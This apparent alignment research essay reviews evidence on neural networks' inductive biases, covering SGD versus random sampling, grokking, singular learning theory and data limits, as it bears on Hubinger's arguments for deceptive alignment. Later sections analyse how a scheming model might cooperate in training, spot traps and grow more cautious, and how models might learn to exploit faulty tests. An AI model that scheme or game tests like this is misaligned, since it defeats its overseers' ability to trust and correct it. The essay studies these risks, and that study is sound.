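Vaintrob argued that learnability matters even more than the prior. On this view, training finds the most efficient solution that is a small change from what the network already has, rather than the most efficient solution overall. Each solution it finds must therefore have a "learning story", a series of earlier solutions that connects it to a generic starting point. Vaintrob thinks the solution that the prior ranks first isn't learnable in any interesting real-world case.

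Vaintrob suggested that a network with concepts of language and logic could still solve parity efficiently, much as today's coding agents could write a program to solve the linear equations. But such a network would contain far more than the compact rule that the prior favours.

Bushnaq replied "I agree with this" and described the slides as a simplified story for an audience. In a fuller answer to Hänni, he argued that a learner that moves locally from one second to the next can still travel a long way, because its current position affects which problem it works on next. For example, someone designing a car might first imagine a world where wheels turn without an engine, then use that design as the starting point for a real car. This is a good reply for systems that choose their own problems, but ordinary training uses a fixed set of examples, so the learner doesn't have that choice.

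In a later comment, Hänni also questioned whether the network's own prior resembles Solomonoff's. Rough calculations suggested that when infinitely wide networks with random weights learn Boolean functions, the process is more like fitting a polynomial than finding a small circuit. Hänni warned that the calculations could be wrong. If they are right, parity may be hard to learn partly because random weights rarely produce it, and not only because gradient descent can't reach it.

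### Comparing training with random sampling

Researchers can separate these two explanations by comparing trained networks with random ones that happen to fit the same data. If both groups behave alike, the optimizer adds little to the prior.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained a network a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used the same 10,000 images and stopped when the network made no training errors. They defined a run's function as the labels it gave to 100 new images, so there were $2^{100}$ possible functions. They then drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, which describes how infinitely wide networks with random weights behave, because drawing random weights until a network fitted all 10,000 images would have taken far too long.

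The two samples had 913 functions in common. These made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws, and a function's frequencies in the two samples usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for trained networks and 1.61% for random ones. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two frequencies for other optimizers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, and for a network that classified film reviews.

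This is good evidence that training can resemble a draw from the posterior. A factor of ten is about 3.3 bits, so the match rules out a 20-bit distortion for the common functions, but not one of two or three bits. The bigger problem for alignment arguments is that the test images came from the same source as the training images. Two networks that follow different rules count as having the same function if the rules agree on all 100 test images.

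Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, offer a possible explanation for such results. The architecture makes simple functions common, so the optimizer only has to sample low-loss weights without adding a bias of its own. A version of gradient descent with added noise would do this exactly, but only if it ran for an unrealistically long time. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also departs from the Bayesian posterior on small scales.

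For very small training sets, researchers can draw real networks at random and keep those that fit the data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues did this and concluded that the optimizer was of secondary importance. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, re-examined the result with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of zeros and sevens. The random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. Trained networks averaged 83.6% when they started from the unusually large weights that Chiang's team had used, but 96.3% when they started from standard weights.

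Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once the network predicts the right labels, and training almost stops. Chiang's team had in effect compared random networks with partly trained ones. Peleg and Hein also found that extra width helped trained networks but not random ones, and that extra depth hurt both.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with larger training sets. They used simulation methods from physics to estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each level of performance. In four tasks, typical networks with low training loss generalized at least as well as networks trained with SGD, though the advantage was smaller in wider networks.

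*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested whether the amount of data explained the conflict. It used networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1, and estimated the test accuracy of a typical network that fits all the training images. The results for the basic network were as follows:

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothes: random | Clothes: gradient descent |
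|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothes, which supports their explanation. But the ratio of random networks' errors to trained networks' errors fell only on clothes, from 1.7 to 1.4. On digits, it rose from 1.7 to 2.2. These networks are also small and unusual, so it is hard to know whether the optimizer's advantage would disappear with far more data.

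Mathematical results suggest that whether gradient descent finds the solutions the prior favours depends on the network's shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified setting in which a network is a product of matrices. They proved that when such a network is wide compared with its depth, weights that generalize well don't make up most of the weights that fit the data, so gradient descent is needed to find them.

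Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for networks of width $W$ and depth $D$. Suppose a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could also explain the data. If someone picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit $n$ examples, the error rate is, up to constants and logarithms, at most about

$$\frac{wdWD}{n}.$$

This works because there are a huge number of ways to extend the small network into a large one that does nearly the same thing. The bound gets worse as $W$ grows, so it doesn't conflict with failures in very wide networks.

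The theorem applies to hidden parity because a layer of 51 units can compute the rule. In a somewhat wider network whose weights have a large enough range, most weight settings that fit the examples would give the right rule, given enough data. The number of examples needed would grow only as a power of the number of bits. Random search could not find such weights in practice, and gradient descent from an ordinary start would also fail, so the obstacle in this case is the search.

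### Equal training scores, different rules

Most of these experiments test networks on data similar to the training data. Alignment arguments are about how networks behave on different data, where results can vary a great deal from one training run to another.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

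Variation like this shows that training doesn't always return the single simplest model. It doesn't prove path dependence, because random draws from a posterior split between two rules would vary too. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later reported more suggestive evidence of path dependence. The copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lie in separate low-loss regions, so a network that starts to settle in one region may have trouble reaching the other. But fine-tuning lasted only three passes through the data, and longer training might have reduced the differences.

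The amount of variation also depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. After correction for the limited size of the test set, the standard deviation between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small networks on addition and then tested them on longer numbers. Runs tended either to succeed or to fail, so few scored near the average.

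Hubinger's path-based argument for scheming works only if the order of learning matters, and *How likely is deceptive alignment?* cites the BERT result as evidence that it does. Hubinger also mentions reinforcement learning, where the same set-up can work well in one run and learn almost nothing in another, though he gives no figures. Those failures are weaker evidence about inductive bias, because a run that learns nothing hasn't fitted the training data and so doesn't show how training selects among models that do fit it.

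In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested more clearly which of two rules networks learn. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify it by checking the nesting or just by counting. A string such as ")(" distinguishes the rules, because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training.

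One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed, and the two-layer networks favoured nesting more. Weight decay made one- and three-layer networks more likely to learn the counting rule, but made two-layer networks more likely to learn the nesting rule. If weight decay simply favoured the rule with the shorter program in an ordinary programming language, it should have pushed all the networks towards the same rule.

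Some networks with one layer and no weight decay classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on half of the negative examples in training. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up this rule early in training and then learned to suppress it on familiar strings. Other one-layer networks passed through a similar phase before they learned to count. If they are right, what a network learns early can affect its behaviour in new situations without showing in its training score.

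The rule a network follows can also keep changing during training. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), training loss was stable and consistent across random seeds, but some runs kept switching between the rules they applied to unfamiliar sentences. The final behaviour of those runs depends on when training stops.

### Grokking and weight decay

Long training sometimes replaces an early solution with a better one. Alethea Power and colleagues named this "grokking" in 2022. The best-understood example is a small network that switches from memorizing sums modulo 113 to computing them by adding angles.

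As *Deep learning as program synthesis* explains, the network represents each number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $2\pi k a/113$, for a few different frequencies $k$. It then uses trigonometric identities to combine the angles for $a$ and $b$, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score that behaves like

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

For the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998. But the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ between frequencies, so adding the cosines together widens the gap between the right answer and the others.

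There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Storing the answers to 30% of them would take about 26,000 bits, while the trigonometric method needs only a few frequencies and a fixed procedure. The usual explanation for the switch is weight decay. If its strength is $\lambda$, training in effect tries to reduce

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Once the network has memorized the examples, the loss $L(w)$ is close to zero, and most of what training can still reduce is the size of the weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, but the trigonometric method needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. The network can contain both solutions because their outputs add together. Training can therefore gradually strengthen the general method and weaken the stored answers while keeping the training predictions correct. Test accuracy jumps late in this process, once the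 stored answers are too weak to override the general method.

The compact solution therefore fits Vaintrob's account of gradual learning, because a partly built version of the trigonometric method already helps, unlike a partly correct parity rule. Musat's theorem gives a reason to expect solutions with very small weights to be compact, but it doesn't guarantee that training can reach them gradually. Weight decay isn't the whole explanation, since researchers have produced grokking without it in some small networks.

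Hubinger's talk treats grokking as evidence against path dependence, because the network ends up with the exact algorithm whatever it learned first. But networks that give the same answers can still differ in important ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared modular arithmetic networks trained with AdamW, a common optimizer with weight decay, to networks sampled from the typical low-loss weights. Both kinds generalized well. After being made to memorize new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

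## Singular learning theory as another measure of complexity

A network drawn at random from all the low-loss weights will probably come from a region where those weights take up a lot of space. Singular learning theory measures how much space each solution takes up. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over about two decades as a version of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks.

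The number of weights is a poor guide to a network's complexity because many settings of the weights compute the same function. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If you double the weights and bias that determine such a unit's input and halve the weights that carry its output, the network still computes the same function. Every ReLU network has this symmetry, but other symmetries depend on what the network has learned. For instance, if all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the function.

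Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to deep learning, explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that many standard theorems in statistics assume every change in the parameters changes the model. Models that meet this condition are called "regular", and the rest are "singular". Neural networks are singular, and their parameters can vary more freely around some solutions than around others.

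### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Let $w^*$ be a solution, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose average loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that has much less influence. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. When it is low, the region shrinks slowly and the solution counts as simple.

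Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and its excess loss is $w^2$. The loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This interval has width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the excess loss is $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 but the second by only a factor of 10.

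When the excess loss is a sum of $d$ squares, one for each of $d$ weights, $\lambda = d/2$. If a model has ten weights but only eight appear in the sum, the other two don't affect the loss, and $\lambda$ is 4 instead of 5. The coefficient is therefore a kind of effective parameter count, divided by two.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ can also be read in bits: each time the tolerance halves, specifying the weights precisely enough takes about $\lambda$ more bits. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a smooth change of coordinates doesn't change the coefficient. It therefore doesn't depend on how the weights are written down, though it does depend on the network's architecture.

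### Trading accuracy against complexity

Watanabe's free-energy formula gives the coefficient's effect on learning. After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner gives the region around a solution a posterior probability proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, where

$$F_n = nL_n + \lambda \log n + O(\log\log n)$$

and $L_n$ is the solution's average loss per example. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, but the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple but slightly inaccurate solution can therefore lead at first and lose later.

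A simple solution might have a learning coefficient of 50, while a more accurate one has a coefficient of 80 and a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example. The lower loss exactly offsets the higher coefficient when $0.001n = 30 \log n$, which happens near $n = 386{,}000$.

| Examples | Extra loss of the simple solution | Its saving in complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 276 | Simple |
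| 100,000 | 100 | 345 | Simple |
| 386,000 | 386 | 386 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 414 | Accurate |

The gap would be 0.001 if the simple rule failed on one example in 1,000 and incurred one extra unit of loss on each such example. So a Bayesian learner could see a few hundred counterexamples to a rule and still prefer it. This theory underlies the warning in *You Are What You Eat* that learning can favour a simpler model over a more accurate one.

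The formula also matters when two solutions have exactly the same loss. Under a prior over fixed rules, data that both rules predict perfectly leave their odds unchanged. Under the formula, the odds keep shifting towards the solution with the lower coefficient, because each new example rules out some of the imperfect weights around both solutions, but more around the one with the higher coefficient. If the coefficients differ by 1, the odds in favour of the simpler solution grow roughly in proportion to $n$, which amounts to about 20 bits after a million examples.

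These figures omit the formula's smaller terms, which could matter a lot when $n$ is modest. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) expect some of these terms to be significant when a learner is choosing between programs, and they regard the coefficient as a starting point.

### A local measure that depends on the data

Most alignment arguments compare the description lengths of two goals in some language. A learning coefficient is instead defined for a particular set of weights in a network, so using it doesn't require separating the goal from the rest of the model. It also depends on the training data, because the loss is an average over that data. *You Are What You Eat* argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and that developers therefore need to understand how data affects a model's internal structure.

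This could affect the comparison between a schemer and an honest model. If a schemer reasons its way to cooperating on every task, small errors in that reasoning would raise the loss, which should give it a higher coefficient. The parts of the network that determine when it stops cooperating add nothing to the coefficient if training never activates them, because changing them doesn't affect the loss. But this also means that training does nothing to preserve them, and the low-loss region around a schemer would include many weight settings in which they no longer work.

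Nobody has tested this reasoning, and doing so would be hard because researchers can estimate the coefficient only at weights they already have. They would need a working schemer and a comparable honest model. For now, the theory is more useful for studying a model during training than for predicting which goal it will have.

### Estimating the coefficient

Exact values are available for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists deep linear networks among the recent additions, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits for small nonlinear ones. For anything larger, researchers start at the trained weights $w^*$, wander around nearby using a noisy form of gradient descent, and record how much the loss rises on average:

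$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The number $\beta$ controls how far the noise can raise the loss, and an extra penalty keeps the weights close to $w^*$. For a loss that is a sum of eight squares, each square contributes 1/2, so the correct value is 4, and the estimate matches it. For real networks, the random movement of the weights is not guaranteed to cover the region properly, and the results depend on the settings.

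Compression offers an independent check on the learning coefficient $\lambda$ as a measure of complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a code that sends a data set of $n$ points by first describing a model can be about $\lambda \log n$ longer than the shortest possible code. For a regular model with $d$ parameters this is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$, so a singular model can be much more compressible than its size suggests. The paper illustrates this with three two-parameter models with learning coefficients of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. To get within 1/256 of the best loss, their parameters take roughly 8, 4 and 2 bits to specify, respectively.

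Urdshals and colleagues then rounded the weights of Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated coefficient, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. This suggests that the estimates track something real in large models. It is weaker support for the theory itself, because the theory concerns very small increases in loss and 0.5 is not small for a language model. They also think there is probably a gap between the estimated and true values of the coefficient.

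The coefficient rose during training, and later checkpoints were harder to compress. Training made these models more complex as they became more accurate, which fits the trade-off in the free-energy formula but not the idea that training steadily moves towards shorter descriptions.

### Following a model through training

In the AXRP interview, Murfet describes a study of language models with about three million parameters. Their behaviour changed qualitatively in four or five stages during training, though most of these stages were hard to see in the loss curve. Singular learning theory predicts something similar for a Bayesian learner, whose posterior can jump from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate. Murfet acknowledges that there is no rigorous justification for extending this from a Bayesian learner seeing more data to gradient descent running for longer. In 2024 he said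 it was uncertain whether such jumps matter in very large models.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied one such change closely. Each training sequence contained 16 input-output pairs that followed a hidden rule, which the network had to infer as it went along. The rules came from a fixed list of $M$, and the researchers varied $M$ from 1 to 32,768. A network could either memorize the list and work out which rule was in use, or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for rules outside the list but is slightly less accurate for those on it.

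With up to 128 rules, the networks ended up memorizing, and with 362 or more they ended up using the general method. Between 16 and 128, they first moved towards the general method and then moved away from it, so their performance on unfamiliar rules improved and later got worse.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free-energy formula. Memorizing a longer list takes more complexity, while the complexity of the general method doesn't depend on the list's length. Consistent with this, their estimated coefficient for the memorizing networks rose with $M$ and passed that of the general method at about the point where the temporary phase began. The accuracy gained by memorizing also shrank as $M$ grew, as the explanation requires. Unexpectedly, the memorizing coefficient stopped rising beyond 32 rules, perhaps because those networks had memorized only part of the list.

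This is fairly good evidence that loss and the learning coefficient both shape how training unfolds, but gradient descent only partly followed the Bayesian prediction. Given enough data, the formula always favours the more accurate solution, yet networks with long lists never stopped using the general method. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little training and limited capacity, but don't settle on one. The trade-off also doesn't explain grokking, where a network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one with the same loss, though they think the smaller terms in the formula might.

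The order of events is uncomfortable for alignment because further training on the same kind of data replaced the simpler rule, which was the one that worked in new situations.

### Simple programs that are not short

Murfet and Troiani apply the theory to programs, building on *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021). A Turing machine is a table of rules for reading symbols, writing symbols and moving along a tape. Murfet and Troiani let each entry in the table be slightly unreliable, so the computer running the program sometimes misreads it. The probability of each misreading can vary continuously, which turns a set of separate programs into a space with volumes and learning coefficients.

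One of their examples is a small machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. There are 30 ways to misread a single entry. When the machine runs for two steps on strings of one or two letters, 24 of these never affect the answer. The effects of the other six cancel to first order in two combinations, so the loss rises quadratically in only four of the 30 directions.

Two programs that compute the same function can have different coefficients, and the shorter program doesn't always have the lower one. Suppose a program reads an instruction once and misreads it with small probability $w$. The excess loss is roughly proportional to the square of the chance of a wrong answer, so it behaves like $w^2$ and the instruction contributes 1/2 to the coefficient. Another program reads the instruction three times and takes the majority. It fails only if at least two readings are wrong,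 which happens with probability about $3w^2$, so its loss behaves like $w^4$ and the contribution falls to 1/4. The voting procedure makes the program longer and adds some complexity. If it adds less than the reduction of 1/4, a Bayesian learner with enough data will prefer the longer program.

So a bias towards low coefficients is partly a bias towards robustness. According to the discussion of *Simple versus short*, it is unknown whether real training has this bias, but one possible sign is that transformers sometimes contain "backup heads", components that take over when another component stops working.

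The choice of language is a problem here too. Murfet and Troiani point out that their coefficients depend on the universal machine that runs the programs. For example, a machine with a built-in shortcut for part of a program would hide all the structure in that part. The invariance theorem limits such differences for Kolmogorov complexity, but Murfet and Troiani know of no equivalent for their coefficients.

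Bushnaq's early sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, suggested that for networks able to run programs, the learning coefficient is "sort of" Kolmogorov complexity. Murfet objected that program length normally enters the theory through the choice of prior, which affects only a constant term, while the coefficient is multiplied by $\log n$. Bushnaq replied that a network able to run programs needs no special prior, because a short program leaves weights free. They eventually agreed that program length gives an upper limit on the coefficient. The true value can be lower, since a network may have a simpler way to make the same predictions than simulating a computer. Bushnaq accepted that his original wording was misleading.

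### When the source of the data changes

Watanabe's results assume that all the examples are independent draws from one distribution, but alignment arguments are mostly about what happens when that assumption fails. Bushnaq's bound in *From SLT to AIT* doesn't need it. The bound limits a Bayesian learner's extra loss, compared with any chosen weights $w^*$, to $C_\epsilon$ bits plus $\epsilon$ per example, where $C_\epsilon$ is the number of bits needed to pick out the weights whose predictions stay within $\epsilon$ of those of $w^*$.

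The learning coefficient is defined by the volume of weights with low average loss on the training distribution, while Bushnaq's $C_\epsilon$ is based on the volume of weights that match $w^*$ on every input the system might ever meet. A weight that matters only after deployment can therefore vary freely within the first volume but not the second. For this reason, a later version of *From SLT to AIT* suggests that the equivalent of $\lambda$ for new situations would be at least as large as the ordinary one, though how much larger is an open question. Ruling out some inputs in advance, such as images above a certain brightness, could make $C_\epsilon$ smaller and the bound tighter.

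Suppose that $C_\epsilon$ behaves like the ordinary volume and is about $50\log_2(1/\epsilon)$. With a million examples, the best tolerance is about 0.00007, and the learner loses at most about 760 bits more than $w^*$ in total, an average of about 0.0008 bits per example. But like Solomonoff's guarantee, the bound doesn't limit when the losses occur, so most of them could come after deployment.

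Bushnaq also asks how close this learner is to one that uses programs with limited time and memory. He offers two conjectures:

1. A learner that uses programs does about as well as any network, with an extra loss of at most $C_\epsilon$ plus the bits needed to describe the network's architecture.
2. A learner that uses a network does about as well as any program, with an extra loss of at most the program's length plus the bits needed to set up a simulated computer in the weights.

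Both also allow a small error per example. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would be almost like changing programming languages. Bushnaq expects only the first to hold in general.

An example from the discussion of *From SLT to AIT* illustrates how unused weights cause a problem for the conjecture. Imagine a transformer that uses one ReLU unit to store each bit of a program. A short program leaves some units unused, and a strongly negative bias keeps them switched off. Their other weights can then vary only while they are too small to overcome the bias, but the conjecture requires them to be able to take any value. *Some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* raises the same doubt about circuits, since a uniform distribution over all circuits up to a certain size might not favour small ones without a carefully chosen set-up.

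### Does the theory explain the bias?

Joar Skalse, who has studied why networks generalize, thinks the theory assumes what it should explain. His post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* notes that a learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map. Watanabe's main theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so they can't show why networks generalize when other overparameterized models do not.

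Skalse gives the example of a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials of degree four. Each coefficient is a product of parameters, with more parameters for higher powers. Skalse argues that the parameters therefore have more freedom around $x^4$ than around simpler polynomials, so the model would learn $x^4$ rather than a simpler polynomial that fits equally well. The model meets the theory's conditions but should generalize badly.

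Skalse also objects to the theory's reliance on unlimited data. Classical statistics already explains why almost any reasonable learner generalizes given enough examples, so the puzzle is why networks do so with relatively few. The theorems also require a smooth loss function, which ReLU networks don't have. He is not worried that the theory describes Bayesian learners instead of gradient descent, because he thinks the two behave similarly in practice.

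In the comments, Murfet wasn't sure which polynomial in the example has the lower coefficient, but he agreed that someone could build a model in which a simple function has a higher coefficient than a complicated one, which is enough for Skalse's argument. In Murfet's view, this shows only that the learning coefficient and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a program from scratch. The learning coefficient, which makes sense only for a particular model, measures how much more information it takes to make a nearly correct solution a little more accurate.

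Murfet then distinguished two questions. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalize at all, but he said it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on the kinds of data people care about. Skalse replied that this was "basically exactly" his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some popular accounts had led readers to think the second question was settled.

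They still disagree about how much progress the theory represents. Murfet points to a formula for the expected error on new data,

$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the best solution and $\nu$ is a second quantity from the theory. The open question then becomes why these three numbers are low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse accepts that this is a real simplification, and believes that low coefficients almost certainly go with simple functions in neural networks. But that belief is an extra assumption about the parameter-function map. Once someone has established it, he argues, the map's bias towards simple functions explains generalization without any need for learning coefficients, so he would rather study the map directly.

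## Unlimited data compared with runs limited by data and compute

Skalse's objection to relying on unlimited data also applies to many alignment arguments, which compare the models that training would produce "in the limit". That phrase can refer to four limits, and each affects a prior differently.

| What grows without limit | Effect on the prior |
|---|---|
| Examples from one source | Evidence outweighs the prior between rules that differ on that source. Rules that agree on it keep their original odds. |
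| Training time on fixed data | No new evidence arrives, but the optimizer's own bias has longer to act. |
| Model size | No new evidence arrives, but more models fit the data, so the bias has more to choose from. |
| Variety of training situations | Evidence eliminates every rule that behaves differently from the intended one in any of those situations. |

### More examples or more kinds of example

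Suppose rule A takes 100 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.01 bits per example, while rule B takes 400 bits and has no loss. After $N$ examples, A's total is $100 + 0.01N$ bits and B's is still 400. The totals are equal at $N = 30{,}000$. A's total is 200 bits lower after 10,000 examples, and B's is 700 bits lower after 100,000.

Another rule, C, takes 380 bits and agrees with B on every training input but not on some others. C stays 20 bits ahead of B, whether there are ten training examples or ten trillion. For a prior over fixed rules like these, only the bias decides between them, and it favours C by about a million to one. But if C gives the correct answer a probability of only 1% in some new situation, adding an example of that situation cuts its lead by about 6.6 bits, so four of them put B ahead.

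Guarantees about performance on new data can hide the difference between B and C. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, study a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with $n$ examples. If the true rule takes $k$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

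For a 400-bit rule, 30,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is about 0.9%. The guarantee applies equally to a learner that returns B and one that returns C, because it does not cover inputs from other distributions.

The experiments compared language models that could read all of their earlier working with models that could read only the part relevant to the current subproblem. Given enough data, both did well on familiar problems, but the models that could read everything failed on problems whose working was only modestly longer. One possible shortcut for these models was to copy an earlier result that happened to equal the final answer in training.

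### The limit that Hubinger's argument uses

The first premise of Hubinger's simplicity argument is that a perfect score requires full understanding of what the developers want. This assumes unlimited variety in the training data. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he calls this condition "the limit of adversarial training".

This assumption rules out models that pursue crude proxies, such as running to the right. It also rules out a model whose goal is for a particular number to appear in the computer's memory, because developers could change the number while leaving their instructions the same. Only the three kinds of model whose goals Hubinger compares remain. Without the assumption, he would also have to weigh each model's errors against its length, as with rules A and B, and include models whose goals are slightly wrong but harmless.

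After the talk, someone pointed out that literally unlimited variety would expose schemers too, because some situations would offer them a real or apparent chance to stop cooperating. Hubinger expected such traps to catch some early schemers, but thought more capable ones would learn to recognize them. He also expected that training a schemer on its failures would usually make it more cautious rather than honest.

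So the argument needs training varied enough to expose every simple proxy but not varied enough to fool a capable schemer about whether it is in training. This is possible because a schemer can reason about whether it is in training, unlike a model that has only learned a simple proxy. But it depends on what developers and models will be able to do, and it doesn't follow from having more data.

### When more data favours the wrong rule

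In experiments on coloured digits, Marty and colleagues increased the amount of data while keeping its source the same. With more images, networks switched from using colour to using shape in one set-up, and from shape to a watermark in another. Their theory uses a two-part code, which adds a rule's length to its losses, as in the example of rules A and B.

The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In the first set-up, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while its colour did so only 75% of the time.

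In the second set-up, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. They also used two opposite colour codes equally often, so colour was useless on its own. A watermark at the edge of each image showed which code applied. Each code had 50 random watermark patterns, and a network that memorized all 100 could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones. But this method would fail on any image with an unfamiliar watermark.

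The theory also predicts that the switch to shape will come earlier if colour is less reliable, and that the switch to watermarks will come earlier if shape is less reliable. Adding more watermark patterns should delay the second switch, because they take longer to learn. The researchers found a strong correlation between predicted and observed switching points across variations like these.

The networks also differed from the theory by changing gradually and mixing features near the switching point. The theory predicts sudden switches because each of its candidate rules uses only one kind of feature. The tests used only small, simple networks, because estimating a rule's length meant training new networks from scratch on many different amounts of data.

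For alignment, the switch away from shape is the more worrying result. Shape would still work in other settings, and networks relied on it most when they had a moderate amount of data. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can therefore protect a robust rule. Similarly, with the faulty coding tests that Mallen and Shlegeris describe, a model might write the intended code while it has seen few faulty tests, then learn to exploit them after seeing many. Pretraining could make such a switch happen earlier, because a pretrained network may already have the parts needed for a complicated rule.

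### Longer training and larger models

Training for longer on the same data can't provide evidence against any rule that already fits it, but it can still change which rule the network follows, as happens in grokking. Whether unlimited training removes the influence of the starting point depends on the problem, as two simple cases in lecture slides from UBC show. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a logistic regression model eventually finds the boundary with the widest margin, wherever it starts. In linear regression with many exact solutions, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weights if it starts from zero, but a different start can lead to a different solution, however long training lasts.

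Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that as models grow, test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where a model is only just large enough to fit all its training data. Statisticians traditionally expected only the first fall and the rise, because a model with too few parameters would miss real patterns and one with too many would fit noise. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports that test error can follow the same pattern as training goes on.

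Hubinger's 2019 post *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* explains the peak by inductive bias. At the threshold, very few models fit all the data, so the bias has little effect on which one training finds. Beyond it, many models fit, and gradient descent can return the one its bias favours. This would also explain why wrong labels raise the peak, since the few models that fit them all at the threshold are likely to be bad. More data can also make a model worse. In one case, test loss rose when the training set became four and a half times as large, because the model needed more capacity to fit the extra examples and so ended up closer to the threshold.

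Hubinger wrote a follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around*, to answer people who expected biases to stop mattering as models and data sets grew. Their reasoning was that enough evidence outweighs any prior. He replied that all the improvement beyond the threshold comes from the prior, because every model there already fits the data. If the bias of gradient descent is roughly towards simplicity, then larger models with zero training error are simpler than smaller ones with zero training error. (He didn't mean this literally about Kolmogorov complexity, since a large network's weights contain a lot of noise that takes many bits to describe.)

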